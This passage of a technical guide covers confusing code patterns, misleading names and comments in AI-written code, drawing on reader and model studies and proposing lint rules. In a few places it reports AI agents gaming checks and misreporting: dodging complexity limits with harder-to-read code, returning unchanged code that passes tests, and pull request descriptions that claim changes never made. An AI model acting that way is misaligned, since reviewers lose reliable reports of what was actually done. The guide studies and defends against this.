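/* Assignment as value */
average = rounded = 2.9;

/* Plain form */
rounded = 2.9;
average = rounded;
```

Someone reading the single line may think that `average` becomes 2.9. It becomes 2.0, because `rounded` can hold only whole numbers, so the decimals are lost before `average` gets the value. The plain form gives the same result, but a reviewer can see that `average` gets its value from `rounded` and ask whether that was intended.

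The same pattern causes a well-known bug in conditions, where `if (a = 0)` sets `a` to zero when the programmer meant `a == 0`. The GNU Coding Standards advise against assignments in `if` conditions but allow them in `while` conditions. Gopstein and colleagues found large effects in both `if` (0.64) and `while` (0.52) conditions, where 0.5 counts as large.

Logic as control flow uses "and" (`&&`) or "or" (`||`) to decide whether a function runs:

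```c
/* Logic as control flow */
++failures < 3 || send_alert();

/* Plain form */
failures = failures + 1;
if (failures >= 3) {
  send_alert();
}
```

C evaluates the right side of `||` only if the left side is false. If `failures` is 1, the first line raises it to 2 and skips the alert because 2 is less than 3. On the next failure, the comparison is false and the program sends the alert. The reader has to know the rule for `||`, notice the hidden addition and reverse the condition.

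A complexity limit can encourage an agent to replace an `if` statement with `&&`, which people misread more often. Under SonarSource's rules, `if (ready) { send(); }` inside two loops adds three points of cognitive complexity, whereas `ready && send();` adds one point wherever it appears. An agent close to its limit can therefore save two points by switching.

### Why readers get the answer wrong

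In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020), 14 programmers explained their reasoning while each worked through eight snippets. All 17 errors they made were on snippets with a pattern suspected of confusing readers. The five students made 14 of the errors, a rate of 35%, and the nine professionals made three, a rate of 4%, so experienced reviewers may gain less from a ban than the first experiment suggests.

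Seven of the errors came partly or wholly from something other than the pattern under test. Two students misjudged `0 && 1 || 2`, which was meant to test operator precedence, because they didn't understand how C treats numbers as true or false. Adding parentheses wouldn't have helped them. Another participant wrongly believed that `&&` and `||` have equal precedence but still got the right answer, because that rule happened to give the correct result with the numbers in that order. A pattern's error rate can therefore include mistakes the pattern didn't cause, and it can understate how much people misunderstand.

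### Java and Python

*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students. Seven of the C patterns had no Java equivalent. For example, Java's type checker already bans `if (4 % 2)` because a condition must be a boolean.

Seven of the 14 tested patterns made mistakes 2.7 to 56 times as likely, though these figures are probably odds ratios. The 132 students each judged seven snippets, so each version of a pattern got only about 33 answers (132 × 7 ÷ 28), too few to measure a 56-fold difference in error rates. An odds ratio of 2.7 would raise a 5% error rate to about 12%, and one of 56 would raise it to about 75%. When students saw both versions side by side, they found the one with the pattern more confusing or less readable for 10 of the 14 patterns. At least three patterns therefore bothered readers without clearly causing errors.

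For Python, José Aldo da Costa and colleagues tracked beginners' eyes and found that atoms took more visual effort to read, according to Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*

### How common the patterns are, and whether they go with bugs

Atoms of confusion are common in real software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) reports an average of one every 23 lines in 14 major C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel. *Prevalence of ‘Atoms of Confusion’ in Open Source Java Systems* reports one every 4.8 lines across 13 popular Java projects. The Java count covers 12 patterns and the C count 15, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

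The link between atoms and bugs is weaker. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) cites a finding that, in the C and C++ projects, changes that fixed a bug were 1.25 times as likely to remove an atom as other changes. This could mean that atoms cause bugs, or that programmers tidy code while they repair it. Some studies of Java projects also linked atoms to bug-prone code, but *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* (Shi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) found that atoms didn't affect how defect-prone open-source Java code was. It suggests that style guides and rules about type conversion may explain why results differ between projects and languages. A ban in Java therefore has better support as a way to help readers than as a way to prevent bugs.

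### Brain responses and perplexity

Confusing code also shows up in brain recordings. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) describes a signal at the front of the head that peaks about 600 milliseconds after the reader looks at an atom of confusion. In ordinary reading, the same signal follows words that are plausible but unexpected, such as "collection" in "he bought her a pearl necklace for her collection", where most people expect "birthday".

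Abdelsalam and colleagues compared these recordings, from 24 programmers reading Java, with the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a language model for code. Perplexity was higher at the atoms than at the same places in the clean versions. Among the confusing snippets, atoms with higher perplexity also drew stronger brain responses, with a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.05 among the clean versions.

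The researchers then used peaks in perplexity to look for confusing code automatically. The peaks fell on 46 of the 72 atoms (64%), but also on 27 of their 72 clean counterparts (38%). The method flagged 112 places in the clean snippets and 115 in the confusing ones, so a linter built on it would raise many false alarms. Detection is even harder for whole files. Borg and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a file's average perplexity and its CodeHealth score across 5,000 Python files, perhaps because an average hides local peaks.

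### Whether the patterns impair models

A model may still process an unexpected pattern correctly. Van de Wetering and colleagues tested this on snippets from three C++ libraries, with and without atoms. They used ChatGPT (GPT-5.3), GitHub Copilot (Claude Haiku 4.5) and, for one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict the output (5 snippets per pattern) | Octal numbers cut ChatGPT's correct answers from 5 to 2 and Copilot's from 5 to 4. Omitted braces cost each of them one answer. Increments, commas and operator precedence made no difference. |
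| Explain the code (20 per pattern) | Nearly every explanation was correct. With octal numbers, accuracy fell to 90%. |
| Remove the pattern (20 per pattern) | This mostly worked. The main exceptions were conditional operators, reused variables and a C++ template technique. |
| Insert the pattern (20 per pattern) | This worked less often. ChatGPT returned code unchanged when asked to reuse a variable. |

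The samples are very small. ChatGPT's drop from 5 to 2 means three snippets went from right to wrong. If octal numbers made no difference, three changes would still all go in that direction by chance one time in eight.

Octal numbers caused the most trouble for both people and models, but post-increment lowered people's scores by 34 points without lowering the models' scores. A model can learn a common pattern from thousands of examples, while a student may have seen it twice. Reviewers may therefore misread a pattern that an agent handles without error. If models and people reliably had trouble with the same patterns, a team could use a model to choose which lines to test on human readers. That match wouldn't show that models and people misread code for the same reason, or that an agent avoids writing code its readers find confusing.

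### Counting the patterns in AI-written code

Nobody appears to have published a count of these patterns in AI-written code. Models learn from projects full of them, so agents may use them as often as people do, or less often if their training favors plain code. A team can count them in its own code in four steps:

1. Write a detector for each pattern that works on the syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the code. A text search can't tell `ready && send();` from `if (ready && open)`.
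2. Read about 50 matches per pattern to find false alarms, and a few hundred lines of code to find what the detector misses.
3. Run the detectors on code the agent wrote without the ban, and on human code from the same project that predates its use of AI.
4. Report each pattern separately, per 1,000 lines without comments. Agents often write more comments, which would make their code look cleaner than it is.

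At the rate found in the C and C++ projects, 10,000 lines would contain about 435 atoms. Chance alone gives that count a margin of error of roughly 10%, or more if a few files contain most of the atoms. Measuring how often rare patterns occur takes a much larger sample.

### From the list to lint rules

Banning everything on the list would overwhelm people. At the Java rate, a 500-line change would trigger about 100 reports. A ban is most useful where people often misread the pattern and the plain form is short. Many patterns also have a familiar use that a rule should leave alone:

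| Ban | Allow | Existing check |
|---|---|---|
| numbers with a leading zero | file permissions such as `0644` in C | ESLint `no-octal` |
| `a = b = 3` and `if (a = b)` | `while ((c = getchar()) != EOF)`, the usual C loop for reading input | ESLint `no-multi-assign` and `no-cond-assign`, GCC `-Wparentheses` for conditions |
| `&&` or its "or" counterpart as a whole statement | both inside conditions | ESLint `no-unused-expressions` |
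| `++` inside a larger expression | `i++` alone or in a loop header | custom rule, since ESLint `no-plusplus` also reports `i++` alone |
| "and" mixed with "or" without parentheses | ordinary arithmetic | GCC `-Wparentheses` |
| `if` and loops without braces | none | ESLint `curly`, clang-tidy `readability-braces-around-statements` |
| a conditional operator inside another | a single choice between two short values | ESLint `no-nested-ternary` |
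| arithmetic as a condition, as in `if (n % 2)` | `if (pointer)` in C, `if items:` in Python | clang-tidy `readability-implicit-bool-conversion`, with pointers exempt |

The conditional operator is the hardest pattern to decide whether to ban. People scored 23 points lower with it in C, but the programming authors Brian Kernighan and Rob Pike recommend it. On Stack Overflow, the most popular way to turn true or false into a number in Java uses it, and commenters called it the most readable. Banning only nested conditional operators is a reasonable compromise.

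Evidence from real faults gives some support to the rule about increments. Boogerd and Moonen found violations of a similar MISRA C rule more often than average on lines that someone later fixed.

Where no existing check fits, or its message doesn't say what to do, a team can write its own. This ESLint setting for JavaScript reports `&&` and `||` only when they form a whole statement:

```json
"no-restricted-syntax": ["error", {
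  "selector": "ExpressionStatement > LogicalExpression",
  "message": "Write this as an if statement. For ||, reverse the condition. Keep the order of the steps and run the tests."
}]
```

Most of these repairs affect a single line, which suits an agent. The gate should run both the tests and the linter afterward. When ChatGPT returned its code unchanged, every test passed even though ChatGPT hadn't done the task. The linter would flag any remaining banned pattern, and the tests could catch a rewrite that reversed the wrong condition.

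## Checking names

Banning confusing patterns helps a reviewer who reads every line, but reviewers often see `shipping_cost(order)`, assume that the function calculates a shipping cost, and move on. The names of functions, variables and other parts of a program, called identifiers, make up about a third of the units of code in large open-source projects and two thirds of the characters.

A misleading name is more dangerous than a meaningless one because it gives the reader no reason to look at the code.

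### Experiments with readers

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java functions from popular libraries, with the function names hidden. For each function, some developers saw the original names of the parameters and local variables from the start. The others saw single letters first, then the original names in two stages. The table shows how long developers took to give a correct explanation.

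| Function | Minutes with original names | Minutes starting from letters | Wrong or missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 | none |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 | none |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 | none |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 | none |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 | 8–12 | 2 of 4 people with original names |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | about the same | about the same | 2 people with original names |

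The original names saved significant time on the first three functions and made no significant difference for `repeat`. On the last two, only people who had the original names from the start made mistakes. `replaceChars` swaps single characters, so replacing "a" with "x" and "b" with "y" turns "bat" into "yxt". The parameter names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` led three of four developers to expect an ordinary search for a piece of text, and two never changed their minds. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable misspelled as `targetSting` held a number instead of a string.

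The developers who started from letters saw the same bad names only after they had worked through the code. The groups were tiny, so the error counts are only suggestive. Still, Avidan and Feitelson weren't looking for bad names, yet they found them in half of the functions they used.

Participants found parameter names more helpful than local variable names in 79% of cases. With `reverse`, everyone who first saw the code with letters in place of names overlooked that the end position is excluded, although the code contained a "- 1". They noticed when they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`.

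In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional C# developers look for bugs in 15-line functions whose identifiers were whole words, abbreviations such as `rqs` for `request`, or single letters. Developers found 0.78 bugs per minute with words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters, so they were about 19% faster with words. The average gain was about a third of the standard deviation of the gains (an effect size of 0.32). If the gains follow a bell curve, about 63% of developers would be faster with words.

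The researchers give the example of a login function with the line `return u == u1 and p == u1`, which looks harmless. With whole words it becomes `return username == user and password == user`, and a reader can see that it compares the password with the username. Names made no significant difference when developers only had to find a syntax error such as a missing semicolon. Comments above each function explained the abbreviations and letters, so the gap could be larger in code without such comments.

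*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve* reports a similar experiment in which 88 Java developers found bugs about 14% faster with descriptive names made of several words. Only the more experienced developers clearly benefited.

Short names aren't always a problem. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues gave people versions of the same functions with different variable names and found no significant difference in people's ability to modify the code, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021). Programmers also associate certain letters with certain meanings, such as `i` for a loop counter. Feitelson's *Reanalysis of Empirical Data on Java Local Variables* examined nearly 640,000 names and found that variables used across a larger stretch of code tend to have slightly longer names. A rule that sets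 the same length requirement for names in a three-line loop and names used across a whole file ignores this practice.

Misleading names also did little harm when people had to trace the code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) cites an experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. They got 40.5% right with the original names, 38.7% with meaningless ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the originals (40.5%), but these percentages represent about 15 of 27 answers and 17 of 42, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

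### How names steer models

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used Face/Off, a method that renames parts of a program without changing what it does, to test how names affect language models. One version uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another takes names from an unrelated function. In one test, a model saw a function and chose between its description and that of the function that had supplied the misleading names, so guessing would be right half the time.

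| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did as well or nearly as well without meaningful names, so they could work out the answer from the code. With misleading names, they often chose the description that matched the names instead.

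The same thing happened when models had to finish a half-written function. One function had started to calculate how far a list of numbers spreads around its average, but when it was given names such as `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo went on to count odd and even numbers. Across the four models, misleading names cut the share of correctly finished functions by 17% to 34%, while placeholders changed it by between −6% and +4%. When the researchers changed a single name and asked for a summary, changing the function's name hurt the summary most.

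Names mattered much less when a few lines of code were enough to determine the answer. When the surrounding code made a variable's type clear, models identified it about equally well whatever the variable's name was. The researchers also tried warning models that names might be wrong and telling them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. This helped, but with two of the models, the best result was still worse than when a program had replaced the names beforehand.

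Shen's main tests used short functions and older models that couldn't run the code. Newer evidence is consistent with Shen's results but more limited. The strongest small model that Le and colleagues tested predicted 64% of outputs correctly with original or meaningless names and 52% with misleading ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code.

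When one agent reviews another's code, its approval may partly reflect the names the writing agent chose. If a function has a reassuring name, the reviewing agent may describe the function by that name and find nothing wrong. Renaming also shifts LLM judges' scores, so a high readability score doesn't show that the names are accurate.

### The names models choose

Models tend to write longer, more conventional names than people do. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written solutions to contest problems with human ones. Most models avoided single-letter names and names ending in a digit, and in one example a model replaced `ml` with `max_length`. The paper also examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers, where the share of Python function names in snake_case (words joined by underscores) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third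 quarter of 2025. Some of these trends began before people used language models for coding.

In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) studied repositories in six languages. Those with commit messages that mentioned a tool such as Claude or Copilot tended to use longer names, and in several languages they used already common patterns more often. Naming styles have also become more alike among recently created repositories. A mention doesn't prove that the tool wrote the code, and teams that use AI may differ in other ways.

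Longer names aren't necessarily more informative. Larsen, Wong and Peruma (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names*, had four models judge 496 function names from scientific notebooks and suggest better ones. The new names had 53% to 66% more words on average. The word each model added most often was "calculate". Changing `MSE` to `calculate_mean_squared_error` helps a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation, but `calculate_variance` adds little to `variance`.

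The four models agreed on a name for only 78 of the 496 functions (16%). Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 65% of the original names and LLaMa 3.3 kept 7%. In a study cited by Avidan and Feitelson, two people chose the same word for a thing less than 20% of the time. An agent that starts each session without memory could therefore write `client` where the existing code has `customer`, leaving readers to wonder whether the two names mean different things. None of the three studies of models' names measured how often this happens within one program.

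Giving the agent a short glossary with one agreed word per concept before it starts would help. The names already in the code matter too. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) found that the names in example code affect what a model writes, and that how informative they are matters more than their length or capitalization.

### A validator that writes to the database

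Names also become wrong when code changes around them. Suppose a web shop has a function that checks an order, and `stock` gives access to a table in the shop's database. Customers have been buying items that are no longer available, so someone asks an agent to fix this. The agent adds the line with `reserve`:

```javascript
function validateOrder(order, stock) {
  if (order.quantity < 1) {
    return false;
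  }
  if (stock.available(order.item) < order.quantity) {
    return false;
  }
  stock.reserve(order.item, order.quantity);
  return true;
}
```

The checkout page now works correctly, but the order form also calls `validateOrder` each time a customer edits the address, to show whether the order can go ahead. If the shop has 10 lamps and a customer wants 3, the first three calls reserve 9 of them. With only 1 left, the fourth call reports that the order can't go ahead, although nobody has bought anything.

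The function has a cyclomatic complexity of 3, its types are fine, and a test of the checkout page passes. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines may approve them, because the task was to reserve stock. Only someone who asks what the other callers expect from a function with this name will see the mistake.

Renaming the function to `reserveIfAvailable` would make the problem obvious wherever the order form calls it. The form needs a separate function, `isAvailable`, that changes nothing. Checkout should keep the check and the reservation in one database operation, or two customers could both pass the check before either reserves the last lamp.

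An agent has a reason to leave the old name alone, because renaming a function means editing every place that calls it, which makes the change larger. A team can ask for the rename as a separate change, as with refactoring.

### What a linter can check

Linters can check the form of a name, but not whether it accurately describes what it names. Avidan and Feitelson make the same point about typical coding conventions, which cover style and formatting but not meaning. The table shows common ESLint checks, each with a bad name it would accept. The last rule in the table comes from typescript-eslint.

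| Check | Rule | Bad name that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals instead of underscores | `camelcase` | `validateOrder` for the function above |
| Minimum or maximum length | `id-length` | `DataInfoContainer` for a customer |
| Banned names | `id-denylist` | `dataObject`, if the list contains only `data` |
| A prefix such as `is` for true-or-false values | `naming-convention` | `isPaid` for an order whose payment has only started |

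Hofmeister and colleagues give the example `DataInfoContainer`, which consists of whole words but doesn't tell the reader that the data describes a customer. Rules that ban short names or specific words can easily lead an agent to produce more names like it, but they still help keep a codebase uniform. Banning a word works well when it is a synonym that the glossary rules out, because the check's message can state the agreed word.

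A linter can also catch some mismatches between a function's name and the calls inside it. This ESLint setting reports functions whose names promise a check but which call something that sounds like a change:

```json
"no-restricted-syntax": ["error", {
  "selector": "FunctionDeclaration[id.name=/^(is|has|validate)[A-Z]/] CallExpression[callee.property.name=/^(save|insert|update|delete|reserve)/]",
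  "message": "Callers expect this function to change nothing. Move the change out, or rename the function and check every caller."
}]
```

The rule would flag `validateOrder`. Because it only compares names, it would miss a write inside a helper named `prepare`, and it would flag a function that validates a file by calling `hash.update()`, which writes nothing to a database.

### Comparing a name with the code

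A stronger check has two readers, either people or models, look at different halves of the function. One sees only the first line and predicts what the function does. The other sees the code with the function's name replaced by a placeholder and without its comments, which can also be wrong. For `validateOrder`, their answers might be:

| Question | Prediction from the first line | Answer from the code |
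|---|---|---|
| What does it return? | whether the order is valid | whether the quantity is at least 1 and enough stock is left |
| What does it change? | nothing | it reserves stock |
| What happens if you call it twice? | the same answer | the second answer may be "false" |

The last two rows show the mismatch. The questions have to be about behavior, because asking the second reader to invent a name and comparing the names would raise many false alarms. None of Avidan and Feitelson's participants gave `indexOfAny` its original name, even though they all understood it.

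A program should hide the name, because telling a model to ignore it worked less well in Shen's tests. The second reader can still make mistakes if the code calls other functions with misleading names, so it helps to check those functions first.

*Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (2026) uses a related idea to produce names. The model first summarizes the code and then names it, with instructions to reflect the code's main purpose and avoid vague or generic words. Other models then rated the names from 1 to 5 while looking at the code. Seeing the name and the code together may influence how a judge interprets the code, a problem the two-reader check avoids.

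A team can also check for side effects by running the function. A test can pass `validateOrder` a stand-in database that records every write, then fail if there are any writes. This test doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the name, but it covers only the inputs it tries.

Checking every name this way would take a lot of work. The best ones to check belong to functions that other parts of the program call, especially when a change makes a function write data, delete something or send a message but leaves its name the same. Before relying on models as the two readers, the team can test them by giving ten sound functions misleading names and mixing these with ten unchanged functions. If the models miss most of the misleading names or object to many of the good ones, people should do the comparison instead.

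## Deciding which comments to keep

A name has room for only a few words, so anything longer that a reader should know has to go in a comment, which doesn't affect what the program does. Most automatic checks skip comments, so a wrong one can stay in the code for years. Comments are usually worth keeping if they give a reason or state what callers may rely on, but not if they repeat the code.

### Three comments on one function

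This Python function calculates the tax on an invoice:

```python
def invoice_tax(prices, rate):
    """Return the total tax in cents.

    Prices are in cents, before tax. Refunds are negative.
    A rate of 0.19 means 19%.
    """
    total = 0
    # Loop through the prices
    for price in prices:
        # Round each item separately. Our accounting system does
        # the same and rejects totals that differ by a cent.
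        total = total + round(price * rate)
    return total
```

"Loop through the prices" repeats the line below it. Deleting it loses nothing, and keeping it means one more line to read and update.

The comment about rounding gives a reason that readers couldn't work out from the code. At a rate of 19%, the tax on a 102-cent item is 19.38 cents, which rounds to 19, so the tax on three such items is 57 cents. Rounding only the total would give 58. An agent told to simplify the function could easily write `return round(sum(prices) * rate)`, which is shorter, has a lower complexity score and gives the same result for any invoice with one item.

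The text in triple quotation marks is the docstring, which tells callers what they may rely on. A type annotation could require a whole number but could not specify that the number is in cents. *Code Comments for Quantum Software Development Kits* (2025) points out that Python keeps docstrings, unlike other comments, while a program runs, so tools can display them to people who never open the function's source code.

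### Experiments with readers

Researchers have studied how comments affect comprehension since at least 1981, when Woodfield and colleagues published a paper on comments and modularization. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) summarizes three later studies. Takang and colleagues found that comments helped people understand a program whatever its naming style. Nurvitadhi and colleagues found that comments on individual Java functions helped, but comments on whole classes made no significant difference. Börstler and Paech found that comments could make code seem more readable regardless of the comments' quality. A team that only asks developers whether comments help may therefore keep bad ones.

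A short label can be enough if it tells readers something new. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) compared a group whose code had labels naming its algorithms with a group whose code had none, and the labels improved comprehension. The function `advance` from the first section would be a good candidate for one, since "Gosper's hack" gives a puzzled reader something to look up.

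Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers judge assertions and how confident they are in their judgments. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition, here whether a function's result is right. The 86 participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, each judged whether ten assertions written by a language model fitted the functions they were meant to check. Some assertions came with a descriptive comment, and that comment could be exact, too strict, incomplete or wrong.

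| Measure | No comment | Incomplete comment | Exact comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 94 seconds | 112 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.99 | 4.25 | not significantly tied to accuracy |
| Correct judgments | 62.7% | 54.3% | no significant gain over no comment |

Even exact comments didn't make people significantly more accurate than no comments did. With incomplete comments, people were less accurate than with exact ones, and more confident than with none. The odds ratio for incomplete versus exact comments was 0.58, which means a 65% chance of a correct judgment would fall to about 52%. This difference is only just significant (p = 0.037), and Kaufman and Murali didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The comparison between incomplete comments and none is only descriptive.

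In this experiment, exact comments translated the assertion into English, and every function already had a docstring. The null result is therefore evidence against comments that repeat code, but the experiment didn't test comments that explain the reasons for the code.

### How a wrong comment misleads a reviewer

One function in the experiment returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incomplete comment on its assertion mentions the common elements and the sorting but doesn't say that duplicates are removed. Everything in the comment is true, so a reader who checks it against the code may not notice the missing condition. Kaufman and Murali report no similar drop in accuracy for comments that were plainly wrong, perhaps because a contradiction is easier to notice than an omission.

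The researchers also watched ten more developers think aloud. In 31 of 50 cases, they read the English description first, formed an expectation and then looked for it in the code. This saves time when the description is right, but a wrong description creates a wrong expectation, which a quick look at plausible code can seem to confirm. In the main experiment, people recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97.

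Generated explanations add another problem. Suppose the rounding comment in `invoice_tax` is missing and someone asks an agent to document the function. The agent might write this:

```python
# Round each item separately, as required by tax law.
```

The comment fits the code, and a reviewer would probably accept it, but the code actually rounds this way because of the accounting system. When the firm replaces that system, developers may keep the rounding for years because they think the law requires it. The agent saw only the code, so it gave a reason that is common for code like this. Its explanation is evidence of what the code does, but it tells a reader almost nothing about why someone wrote it that way.

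An agent that documents its own change also has the task description, which makes its explanation more useful. But *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found descriptions that understated what a change covered or listed changes the agent hadn't made. Only 1.7% of pull requests had severe mismatches, but these took 3.5 times as long to merge. Names can also mislead the agent, as Shen's experiments showed. Asked to document `validateOrder`, an agent might write "Checks an order without changing anything" even if the function modifies the order. The docstring would then match the name only because the agent based it on the name, and the reviewer could not tell this from the match.

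### Comments in AI-written code

Whether AI writes more comments than people depends on the tool and on how comments are counted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the lines added by 8,933 pull requests from five agents and from people, made between December 2024 and July 2025. One version of Mao's GitHub comparison found more comments in AI code, but another, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), found almost identical shares of comments in AI and human code. The table also includes the Java experiment by Borg and colleagues.

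| What the study counted | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who added comments in the Java experiment | 79% with an assistant | 54% without |
| Comment lines among added lines, median pull request | Claude Code 7.6%, Copilot 6.5%, Cursor 4.2%, Codex and Devin 0% | 0% |
| Comment lines per file on GitHub | 18.0% | 18.0% |

Pull request size partly explains the zeros. The median human pull request changed 52 lines and the median Claude Code one changed 495, and a small change is less likely to need any comment. Mao's result is biased in the other direction because the team used comments to identify AI code, so every AI file had at least one.

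None of these studies counted comments that restate the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used two language models to examine successful agent patches that were longer than the human fix. The models flagged excessive documentation in about 20% to 30% of these patches, a category that includes comments on obvious code and comments about what changed rather than why. However, the models were instructed to treat the human fix as optimal, so they could also have flagged a useful docstring that the human had left out.

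Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 models for real Python projects. Of the edits that weren't needed to pass the task's tests, 5% were changes to comments or formatting, 13% were documentation, and 61% were the agents' own tests.

Most of what agents write about code seems to survive, though the evidence covers documentation files, not comments inside code. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that where agents had written most of the additions, an average of 86.8% of the added lines remained, and people did little editing afterward. This makes the researchers concerned about review, since a line can survive because it is good or because nobody read it.

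Comments can become outdated when the code changes. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) found that 63.2% of 29,669 agent pull requests changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 77.5% for refactoring, which often needs no new documentation. Of the code files changed without documentation, 24% were changed again within 90 days in a pull request that also changed documentation, compared with 48% of the files changed with documentation. The study did not compare agents with human developers, and it counted a pull request as undocumented even if the agent had updated a docstring.

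Newly generated AI comments usually match the code. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), a classifier flagged 15.05% of human comments as inconsistent with the code, but no more than 4% of the comments from any of six language models. The models were describing the current code, while some of the human comments had probably been accurate until someone changed the code. A comment that only paraphrases the code also passes such a test easily, so passing doesn't show that a comment is worth keeping.

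### Rules that a gate can enforce

A minimum number of comments is a bad rule, because an agent can meet it with filler, which may also sway an LLM judge. It is better to require particular comments in particular places:

| Rule | Existing check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every public function has a docstring | Ruff `D103`, or `jsdoc/require-jsdoc` for JavaScript | a docstring such as "Calculates the invoice tax" |
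| The docstring describes the actual parameters | Ruff `D417`, `jsdoc/check-param-names` | a wrong description of the right parameter |
| Examples in docstrings work | Python's `doctest` | behavior that the examples don't cover |
| No comment repeats the next line | `no-ai-obvious-comments` | a paraphrase in different words |
| Every to-do note has a reference or a deadline | `no-orphan-todos` | an invented ticket number |

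The last two rules come from an ESLint add-on. AI Guardrails' *Rules* describes both but gives no accuracy figures, so a team should read about 50 reports from the rule on comments that restate code before letting it block a merge.

Private helper functions don't need long docstrings. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) treated these as redundant, along with section banners, paraphrases of the next line and remnants of debugging. Agents that work on the code later probably don't need them either, since in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) a description helped an agent only when it stated an intention or a contract that the code didn't reveal.

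An agent should wait until the tests pass before deleting comments that repeat the code, because comments can help a model while it is still writing. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) reports that this benefit depends on what the comments contain.

Docstring examples are the most reliable of these checks because they run. For `invoice_tax`, one example protects the rounding rule:

```python
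    >>> invoice_tax([102, 102, 102], 0.19)
    57
```

If an agent later rounds only the total, `doctest` gets 58 and reports the difference.

### Detecting comments that disagree with the code

The simplest way to detect outdated comments is to flag every change to a function that doesn't update its docstring or nearby comments. Many of these changes don't require new comments, so the flag should serve only as a reminder for the author to reread the existing ones.

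Other tools try to compare the meaning of comments and code. Early ones used hand-written rules, for example to check whether the code matched a comment about a permitted range of values. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) traces the later move to trained models. *DocPrism* (2025) ranks C4RLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for the task, as the best detector on a public set of Java examples. A team can also ask a general model whether a function and its docstring agree. *CASCADE* (2026) warns that general models contradict themselves and guess what unfamiliar functions do, and uses automatically generated tests instead.

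Benchmark scores don't tell a team how many reports will be real, because that depends on how rare mismatches are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of mismatches and wrongly flags 10% of good comments, and a team runs it on 1,000 comments. These accuracy figures are invented, while the two mismatch rates come from the classifier's results for human and AI comments:

| Share of comments that are wrong | Real mismatches found | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
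|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| 4% | 32 | 96 | 25% |

Even with a detector this good, three out of four reports on fresh AI comments would be wrong, so its reports should appear in the review but not block a merge. A team can test a detector on its own code by searching the project's history for corrections to outdated comments, then running the detector on the version just before each correction. Running it on 50 comments that a developer has confirmed as correct estimates the false alarm rate.

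Some tools repair comments that don't match the code. *CCISolver* (2025) detects mismatches and rewrites the comment, and *LLMCup* (2025) uses a language model to update comments after a code change. Both approaches assume that the code is right. If an agent breaks the rounding in `invoice_tax` and a tool then changes the comment to "Round the total", the only sign of the bug disappears. At least for docstrings and comments that give a reason, a person should decide whether the code or the comment is wrong before anyone changes either.

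No detector can confirm the reason a comment gives, so the comment should point to something a reviewer can check, such as a ticket, a contract or a specification. "Accounting rejects totals that differ by a cent, see ticket 4127" is better than "required by accounting" because a gate can check that the ticket exists and the reviewer can open it.

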